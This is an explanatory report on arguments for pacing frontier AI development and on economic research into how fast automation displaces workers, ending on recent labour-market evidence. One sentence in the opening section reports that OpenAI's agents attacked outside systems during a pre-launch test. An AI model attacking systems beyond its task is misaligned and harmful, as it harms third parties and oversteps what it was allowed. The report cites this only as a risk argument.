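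The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.75%. The 2.5% figure comes from spreading deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are young enough to survive several years of waiting. With the actual rate, the formula's best delay in the 20% example grows from 8.1 months to about 11 years. The aging of today's population shortens this a little, but the best delay stays close to a decade if safety research keeps reducing the risk by 10% a year for that long.

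Another weakness is that the calculation places all of the AI risk at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test, before any launch, so rushing to reach that point also carries risks. Pausing just before launch would also require a developer to hold back as its product became most valuable, and Bostrom himself says that any lead the front-runner has is a few months. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position that Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

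The slowdown many people want is also milder than the word suggests. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed "Pacing the Frontier", as saying that he and most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, expects pacing to make progress faster overall: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." If Kapoor and his colleagues are right that hospitals, firms and regulators are the real bottleneck, a year's delay at the frontier might hardly change when most people receive the benefits. The delay would do more harm if AI could have sped up clinical trials during that year.

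### Regulatory capture and commercial interests

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. A large company can spread the cost of audits, lawyers and safety teams over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up cannot. A rule that slows everyone can also protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

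Commercial motives for proposing a slowdown are easy to find. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of why they liked it.

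A company can gain from a rule that is also good for the public, so it makes more sense to judge the rule by what it requires and who checks than by the company's motive alone. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait and has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that sets it back while its competitors carry on. But Parekh notes that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups, and outside evaluators with real access would make it harder for the leading companies to shape the tests in their own favor.

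The charge also fits some supporters of a slowdown poorly. Senator Bernie Sanders, in a letter that Mowshowitz reprints, told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development altogether. A pause would hurt the largest companies most. Amodei's plan also failed to win over much of the industry's political audience. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

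Opponents of pacing have commercial interests too. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Ravi Kumar S, 2026), an opinion essay published in TIME on 28 September, takes the opposite side from Amodei. Kumar is chief executive of Cognizant, a large technology services company that installs and runs software, including AI, for other businesses. More capable models give Cognizant more to sell, although they could also do some of the programming it charges for. Kumar's commercial interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to treat his argument with the same caution as Amodei's.

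### Competition with China

Amodei argues against a full pause because authoritarian countries would keep developing AI anyway, and critics of pacing apply the same argument to milder slowdowns. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow AI development for a while and still catch up because of its advantage in computing power. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and thinks this matters more than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers, so a country with more chips can run more AI scientists and experiments at once. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if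 China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, if export controls broke down, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

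## Why the speed of automation can matter as well as its extent

If AI will eventually take over a certain amount of work, a slowdown protects workers only if losing those jobs gradually does less harm than losing them quickly. This isn't obvious, because a delay also postpones any income gains from the technology. Economists have modeled fast and slow automation leading to much the same end point, and they find that speed itself can do harm. But most of these models assume that displaced workers can find other jobs, which may not be true with general AI.

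### A queue for retraining

Suppose that a million workers lose their jobs to AI and that the country can retrain 100,000 people a year. If the losses come evenly over ten years, 100,000 people need retraining each year and all of them get it without waiting. If the same losses come over three years, about 333,000 people need retraining each year and most have to wait. Suppose also that a tenth of those still waiting at the end of each year give up and leave the workforce for good. The figures below are in thousands.

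| Year | Lose their jobs | Retrain | Leave work for good | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 100 | 23 | 210 |
| 2 | 333 | 100 | 44 | 399 |
| 3 | 333 | 100 | 63 | 569 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 47 | 422 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 32 | 290 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 | 19 | 171 |
| 7 | 0 | 100 | 7 | 64 |
| 8 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

About 236,000 people never work again, although the number of jobs lost and the retraining programme are the same as in the slow case. Around 105,000 of them give up in the years after the layoffs stop.

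The loss depends heavily on retraining capacity. If the country could retrain 200,000 people a year, the loss from the three-year transition would be about 87,000 workers instead of 236,000. If it could retrain only 20,000 a year, the loss would be about 626,000 with the three-year transition and 557,000 with the ten-year one. The faster transition would then add only 69,000 to the loss, because the retraining system would be overloaded at either speed.

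Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, builds a fuller version of this queue. AI eventually takes over 35% of all work, and has done a tenth of that at the start. On the slower path, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years, and on the faster path it takes 4.4 years. The number of people who finish retraining each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 U/Z)),

where U is the number waiting and Z is the most the system can handle in a year. When few people are waiting, they take about ten months each on average. As the queue grows, the total approaches Z and each person's chance of finishing soon gets smaller.

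Workers in this model decide whether to drop out by comparing the prospect of a new job with alternatives such as disability benefits or early retirement. Faster adoption makes waiting less attractive because the queue is longer and because many retrained workers reach the remaining occupations at about the same time, which lowers pay there.

Levy Yeyati's main comparison sets capacity at 2.6% of the workforce a year, just enough for the peak of the slower transition. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% in the slower transition and 26% in the faster one, or about 2.5% and 8.2% of the whole workforce. The 8% is a starting point rather than a finding, because Levy Yeyati adjusted the model to match a 2024 US survey of people who had lost their jobs.

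### Whether the extra speed is worth it

Faster adoption also brings higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI would eventually have to raise productivity by 12.0% for the faster path to break even, counting only lost output. The threshold falls to 7.2% if he values the free time of people who stop working at 58% of the earnings they give up. He compares these thresholds with OECD scenarios in which AI raises productivity by 4.1% or 9.4% over ten years. The faster path is justified in the optimistic scenario only if free time is counted, and it is not justified in the pessimistic scenario on either measure.

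The break-even gain changes with capacity in the same way as the losses in the worked example.

| Yearly capacity, as a share of the workforce | Break-even gain, counting free time | Break-even gain, output only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Acceleration does little extra harm when there is plenty of capacity. It does the most when capacity is limited but not severely short. When the shortage is severe, it does somewhat less, because so many people give up even in the slower transition that fewer are left for acceleration to drive out. The lower figures at the bottom of the table therefore reflect how badly workers fare even when automation is slower.

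Employers have no reason to take the queue into account, so a firm may automate at the worst moment even when waiting would be better for the country. In the main comparison, one extra worker who loses a job at the peak of the slower transition costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings. Slightly less than half of that comes from the worker's own lost time and earnings. The rest, 1.29 years of earnings, falls on other people in the queue, who have to wait longer. Economists call this an externality, because whoever causes the cost does not pay it. If the same job disappeared five years later, the cost to others would be only 0.46 years of earnings, partly because the queue would be shorter and partly because the calculation gives later costs less weight.

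All this depends on a capacity that nobody has measured. A capacity of 2.6% of the workforce would mean retraining more than four million Americans a year, whereas the main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Those figures are not directly comparable, because most people who lose a job find another without a government course, but the gap between them shows how wrong the 2.6% figure could be. The extent of automation matters too. The gain needed to justify the faster path is 7.2% if AI takes over 35% of work, but it would be 3.8% if AI took over 25% and 9.9% if it took over 45%.

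In an earlier version of the model, published as a working paper in February 2026, Levy Yeyati showed that the best speed of automation is lower than the one firms choose when left alone, and that this best speed is higher in a country with better retraining. A government could slow adoption while it expands retraining and then let adoption speed up. However, the February version includes no new kinds of work and mostly leaves out the higher pay that other workers get when output rises. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that omitting those pay rises overstates the case for intervening.

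That model also shows why average wages can mislead. The remaining occupations can pay more in the long run after a fast transition than after a slow one, because so many potential workers have left the labour force. Anyone who looked only at the pay of people with jobs might conclude that the fast transition had gone well.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can come too fast even without a retraining queue. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that it is enough for workers to take a long time to change occupation and be unable to borrow much against what they will earn afterwards.

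A clerk's pay might fall from $40,000 to $25,000 when software takes over much of the job, and the clerk might expect to earn nearly $40,000 again after five years of searching and retraining. If a bank would lend against that later income, the clerk could spend about the same amount every year. Hardly any bank would, so the clerk cuts back in the early years, when an extra dollar would help most. The employer discounts future profits at the market interest rate, so it values a dollar today only slightly more than a dollar next year. Beraja and Zorzi describe the displaced workers as effectively more impatient than firms. When firms decide how much to automate, they ignore that they are lowering workers' incomes when they most need the money.

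A government can improve on this even if it doesn't care about equality. In the simplest version of the model, it can make displaced workers better off, and no one else worse off, by taxing automation and running programmes that influence how workers change jobs. Slower automation makes the economy in the model more efficient because workers get income in the years when they value it most, whereas economists usually treat redistribution as a trade-off between efficiency and fairness.

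Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version of their model to US wages since 1980. In this version, firms complete half of the automation in 16 years without government intervention, and in 22 years under the best policy. That policy starts with a tax of about 5% on automation, raises it to 7% over a decade, and lowers it to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other existing workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

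That is a small gain, and the estimate has changed a great deal. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, twenty times as much. They still concluded after their revisions that automation is too fast, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on how economists build the model. The figures also come from a period in which machines took over routine jobs over decades. A faster change that affected more occupations at once could do more harm, though it would be well outside the experience the model is based on.

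The argument for slowing automation also depends on governments being unable to help workers directly. If a government could pay displaced workers enough to get them through the years of low income, it would have no reason to slow automation on these grounds. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that about $20,000 would help the average displaced worker as much as the tax would. Paying that to everyone affected would cost far more than the United States budgets for its existing programme for workers displaced by trade.

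### A tax that falls to zero

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also recommend a temporary tax on automation, but mainly because displaced workers need the money more than other people do. They derive a formula for the best tax on a particular technology in a particular year:

τ = Σₓ (ℓₓwₓ / m) × (χₓ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln wₓ / ∂ln k).

Here τ is the tax rate, and Σₓ means calculating the rest for each occupation x and adding the results. In the first bracket, ℓₓ is the number of people still working in the occupation and wₓ is their wage, so ℓₓwₓ is its total wage bill. Firms' spending on the technology is m. The tax should be higher when many workers are still in the affected job relative to the amount of technology in use.

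In the second bracket, χₓ is the benefit to society of giving an extra dollar to someone in occupation x, and χ̄ is the average of this benefit across all workers. The bracket is positive for people who have lost income and negative for those doing better than average. The third bracket is the percentage by which wages in the occupation fall when k, the amount of technology in use, rises by 1%. If the technology hardly affects wages, taxing it would do little for workers.

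Suppose, with invented numbers, that clerks earn $200 billion, twice the $100 billion firms spend on the software replacing them. An extra dollar does 20% more good for a clerk than for the average worker, and 1% more software lowers clerks' wages by 0.2%. The clerks then add 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. Workers in other occupations also add something, because they need the money less and gain from the software, so both of their factors are negative and the product is positive. If, some years later, half the clerks have found other work and firms spend twice as much on software, the remaining clerks add only 2 points. Once all of them have moved, the tax is zero, because nobody is left in the old job to protect.

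Lehr and Restrepo study the automation of routine jobs in the US from the mid-1980s on and find that the best tax on it would have started at 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers could save and share risks. They estimate that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to better jobs each year. At that rate it takes about 26 years for half of a group to move, although retirement and new workers starting elsewhere make the adjustment faster. Without a tax, automation raised the welfare of other workers by 8% and lowered that of affected workers by 1% to 3%. The best tax would have turned that loss into a gain and reduced the other workers' gain by 1 or 2 percentage points.

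But a tax also props up wages in declining jobs, which gives people less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the tax falls to zero faster and in some cases eventually becomes a subsidy to reward people for moving.

They also find that slowing the use of a technology has very different effects from slowing its improvement. When they made the technology improve half as fast and left it untaxed, welfare fell by 0.42%. A small tax prevents only the uses that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money that the government can hand out. When the technology improves more slowly, every user pays more for it, and nobody receives the difference.

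That is a reason to slow the adoption of AI, but not the development of its capabilities. The result does not always hold, because Lehr and Restrepo show that slower progress can raise welfare when automation is not taxed, workers are slow to move to other jobs and displaced workers lose a lot. It also doesn't answer people who want to slow frontier AI because they think it is dangerous, since the only harm in the model is that some workers lose income. But anyone who wants slower frontier development only to protect jobs has to explain why limiting adoption would not protect them with less economic loss. One possible answer is that governments may be unable to define automation well enough to tax it.

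### What if AI can do the other jobs too?

All these models include some work that machines do not take over, so displaced workers have other work to move into, though the move may be slow and expensive. Beraja and Zorzi model one occupation that firms can automate and one that they cannot. In Lehr and Restrepo's economy, wages rise in the unaffected occupations, and in Levy Yeyati's, people continue to do 65% of the work.

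Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new occupations would keep people employed if AI could do everything people can. This challenges a common reply to fears about AI, that new technology has always created new kinds of work. They point to prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. This new occupation consists of old activities, such as deciding what result you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether it will do. If machines can perform all the basic activities that make up human work, they can also perform new jobs that combine them.

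Pascual Restrepo, who wrote *Optimal Gradualism* with Lehr, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that AI can do every kind of useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, whereas hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves and work alongside machines on the rest.

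Either way, the cost of computing power limits workers' pay. If $30 of computing power can do an hour of an accountant's work, no firm will pay an accountant more than $30 an hour. The wage does not fall to zero, because computers that do accounting cannot do something else at the same time. But as computing power grows, total income grows while wages stay below their limit. Labour's share of national income therefore shrinks towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of the computers.

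Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn no less than they did before AGI. If they did earn less, the economy could produce more by moving some of them to a zone without AI, where they would work as before and earn their old wages. But this argument fails if those workers also need land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, since AI would help expand their supply.

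Restrepo's promise is also weaker than it sounds, because the "before" is an economy in which computers do no work. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do 61% of tasks, and the remaining human work is scarce and well paid as a result. Wages could fall a long way from that level without falling below Restrepo's minimum.

How quickly workers lose out depends on whether software or computing power is scarcer. If computing power is scarce, AI may be able to do a job for years before it is worth using for that job, and the change is gradual. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages may drop suddenly. Pausing the development of new models while companies went on building data centres could therefore make later job losses more abrupt. Bostrom similarly warned that AI might leap ahead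 when a pause ended.

### When slowing down only delays the loss

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in machines. Automation pushes workers into the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and the crowding lowers pay. Investment raises pay because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if machines never take over every task.

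If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. When it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In both cases wages end up at the same level, slightly more than a third of the starting wage with Korinek and Suh's figures, and stay there while the economy grows by 18% a year. Retraining cannot solve this, because people are no longer scarce in any occupation.

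In that situation, slowing down only postpones the loss. The delay still has some value, since a 50-year-old who gets another 15 years at a good wage may be able to retire before wages collapse. It would also give a country more time to decide who should own the machines or share in their earnings. But Korinek and Suh find that although slower automation could bring workers large gains, it would mean giving up a growing share of output.

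Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even though machines could do them. If there were enough of these jobs, workers would remain scarce and wages could keep rising. This would change the economy's long-run outcome, which slowing automation would only delay.

Speed can affect the long-run outcome if there are always harder tasks left for people to do. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages grow by about 2% a year when that percentage is 1%, and wage growth peaks when it is 9%. Above 9%, automation starts to outpace investment and wages grow more slowly. At 18% or more, wages stop growing in the long run. The exact numbers are not realistic, but in the model faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them, even though they never run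 out of work. To avoid the harm, a country would have to keep automation below the critical rate permanently, because a temporary pause would only delay the same outcome.

This result holds only if nothing else is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, the economy eventually cannot invest fast enough to keep workers scarce, however slowly automation proceeds. In their example, wages peak after about ten years even though machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year.

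A temporary slowdown would probably help most in the last scenario, where AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, but then automates the rest slowly. Wages collapse much as they do on the five-year path to full automation, and start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up. If AI took over the first group of tasks more slowly, investment would have more time to keep pace, and fewer people would have to live through the collapse.

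A government in the third or fourth year of falling wages could not tell from the wage figures alone whether a recovery was coming. It would learn more by tracking whether displaced workers were moving into jobs that AI could not do, and how soon AI could do those jobs too.

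## Whether work is disappearing faster than workers can move

Economies have usually adjusted to new machines and new competitors, but often over decades, and the people who benefited were often not the ones who had lost their jobs. Three well-studied cases show how this happened. The evidence on AI covers only about four years, and economists disagree about how to interpret it.

### How long past adjustments took

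Britain's Industrial Revolution is the slowest of the three. *Engels' Pause*, a 2009 article by the economic historian Robert Allen, compares existing estimates of British output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The pause is the earlier period, when wages lagged behind output. Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's industrial towns in 1845, near the end of the pause.

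Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages suffer when automation outpaces investment. He argues that new technology made capital scarce and profitable, so its owners took most of the gains at first, but they reinvested enough of their profits for wages to catch up eventually. Other historians dispute the timing, and Gregory Clark's wage figures show an earlier rise. War and rapid population growth also held wages down. If Allen is right, pay did not begin to keep up with output until around 1840, when someone born in 1780 was 60.

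American telephone operators went through a much faster change. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next 20 years AT&T, which ran most of the telephone system, installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares cities that adopted it early with cities that adopted it later. When a city adopted it, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50% to 80% almost at once.

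Women who reached working age after automation were as likely to have a job as before. Many became typists and secretaries, while others took lower-paid work such as waitressing. But when Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual women from one census to the next, they found that existing operators in the automated cities were less likely to be working ten years later. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

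In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how exposed each one was to growing imports from China. To rule out causes specific to America, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

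Import growth levelled off around 2010, and by 2019 the affected areas had gained back more jobs than they had lost. However, *Places versus People*, a 2025 paper by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, reports that most of the recovery came from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. They took service jobs, many of them poorly paid, in fields such as health care, education and retail. The shock also made people less likely to move to another area, although economists usually expect workers to leave places where jobs are disappearing.

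In both American cases, the next generation adjusted better than the workers who lost their jobs. So far, AI seems to be having the opposite effect, making it harder to get a first job while sparing people who already have one. It also threatens the clerical work that replaced operator jobs for the next generation, since clerical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

### The missing office jobs

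The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers change careers, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

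Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the wider economy, that share hardly changed.

The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) dates the start of the job losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so AI can hardly have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

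RAISE US also has a reason to draw attention to the problem. It began with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3% said AI had cost them a job since 2023. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

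Three percent of a workforce of roughly 160 million is nearly five million people. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so five million would be a small share of all job losses over three and a half years. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost their jobs, and they could not have told Dixon about jobs that employers had decided not to advertise.

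### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

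From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of economy-wide job losses.

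The 19% shortfall in this group amounts to only roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups.

The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. But layoffs may be starting to matter for some workers. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment insurance, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

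The effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to its model, Claude, or work on them with its help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, with no such decline where they mainly use Claude as an assistant. They suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would explain why beginners are hurt first. It would also mean that fewer beginners get the practice they need to become experts.

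### Other explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and more than AI changed after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while allowing for other possible causes. These estimates cover workers aged 22 to 25 in firms with records back to 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
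|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the result, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a gap of zero. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates' prospects, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But AI may be hurting them because it can do the work a degree prepares people for. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They consider a gap of anywhere from 9 to 18 points plausible.

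Economists also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI and hiring. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and still found a link.

The pandemic makes the timing harder to interpret. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, gaining an advantage of about 13 points that they had lost by November 2022. They then fell about 17 points below their earlier level. A return to normal after the hiring boom should have stopped at that earlier level, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the further decline as evidence that AI may be involved. But their figures imply that exposed occupations lost about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT appeared, so the decline did not speed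 up.

The gap is also much smaller in a large national survey by the Census Bureau, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the answers. The evidence is therefore stronger for white-collar industries than for the economy as a whole.

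In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

### Denmark and South Korea

In a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) examined whether firms that use AI behave differently from firms that do not. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024 and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. On average, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the results rule out an effect of more than 2% by December 2024.

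Work changed in other ways. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used one every day and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with some kind of AI initiative had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

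Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms start using AI and then stop hiring beginners.

The Danish data do not rule out a less direct effect. An accounting firm without AI might stop hiring juniors because it is losing clients to a rival that uses AI, or because it expects to buy AI soon. Hiring would then fall at both firms, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Comparing occupations would, but it can also make AI look responsible for unrelated problems in office work. The Danish data are also nearly two years old and mostly describe people asking chatbots for help, whereas AI agents can now carry out longer pieces of work on their own.

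South Korea shows a similar split between young and old. In October 2025, researchers at the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, reported that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs over three years, 208,000 of them in industries with high exposure to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs over the same period, including 146,000 in those industries.

The number of young South Koreans is shrinking, so some of the job losses would have happened without AI. The shrinking population does not explain why almost all of the losses were in industries exposed to AI, but a slump in technology after the pandemic might. The Korean and Danish evidence makes purely American causes less likely, such as a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for US companies. The evidence is weaker against interest rates as a cause, because they rose in all three countries.

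### Why unemployment has not jumped

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in US survey data for June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. A rise might be expected if young people are struggling to get office jobs. Including people who want a job but do not count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

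Fairlie and Wu's result suggests that graduates are finding jobs, but it does not show whether these are the jobs they trained for. It is compatible with the payroll evidence, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is not unemployed. Employment of young people grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations, so many of them probably found other work.

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations. If the share of people working in offices falls from 30% to 28% in a year, for example, 2% of workers have in effect moved to other work. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later update found no connection between AI use and changes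 in employment or unemployment. The mix has been changing only somewhat faster than it did after earlier technologies arrived. Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026) reports that the Yale team sees effects similar to those of the early internet.

These results are strong evidence that AI has not yet transformed the labour market. They are less informative about beginners, because a shortfall in beginners' jobs equal to about 1% of all jobs would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

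Pay may be a better early sign than unemployment, since American translators' pay slipped long before their job numbers did. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) classify occupations by how much people use Claude for them. They estimate that real wage growth in high-use occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but find no detectable effect on employment. Wage growth fell most for low earners, with no significant effect for top earners.

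Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the opposite, that employment changes but base pay hardly does. One possible reason is that Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, where the much larger number of older workers could hide a drop in jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out bonuses and overtime, but those matter most in well-paid jobs, where Edlich and Slok find no significant effect.

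### More code, but not much more software

AI can make workers much faster at one task without replacing many of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

One reason may be that writing code is only part of the job. Someone also has to decide what to build, check the code, test it and fix whatever goes wrong. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work on a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes

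0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of the original time, so the same team can finish about 1.3 times as many. Even if the code took no time at all, the team could finish only 1.56 times as many, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The 36% is an invented figure chosen to match the result, and some of the extra code may simply have been less useful.

The effect on jobs depends on how much more software customers want. The company needs as many people as before if they want 30% more, but about 15% fewer if they want only 10% more. Anyone who looked only at the rise in coding activity would expect far larger job losses than in either case.

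The gap between code and finished software could close quickly, though. If AI also became good at testing and checking, the remaining 64% of the work would start to shrink, and releases could rise much faster than they have so far. Employers would then need fewer programmers unless demand for software rose just as fast. The slow growth in releases shows that human work still limits what AI can deliver, but we can't infer from it how long that will last.

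### What would show that workers are falling behind

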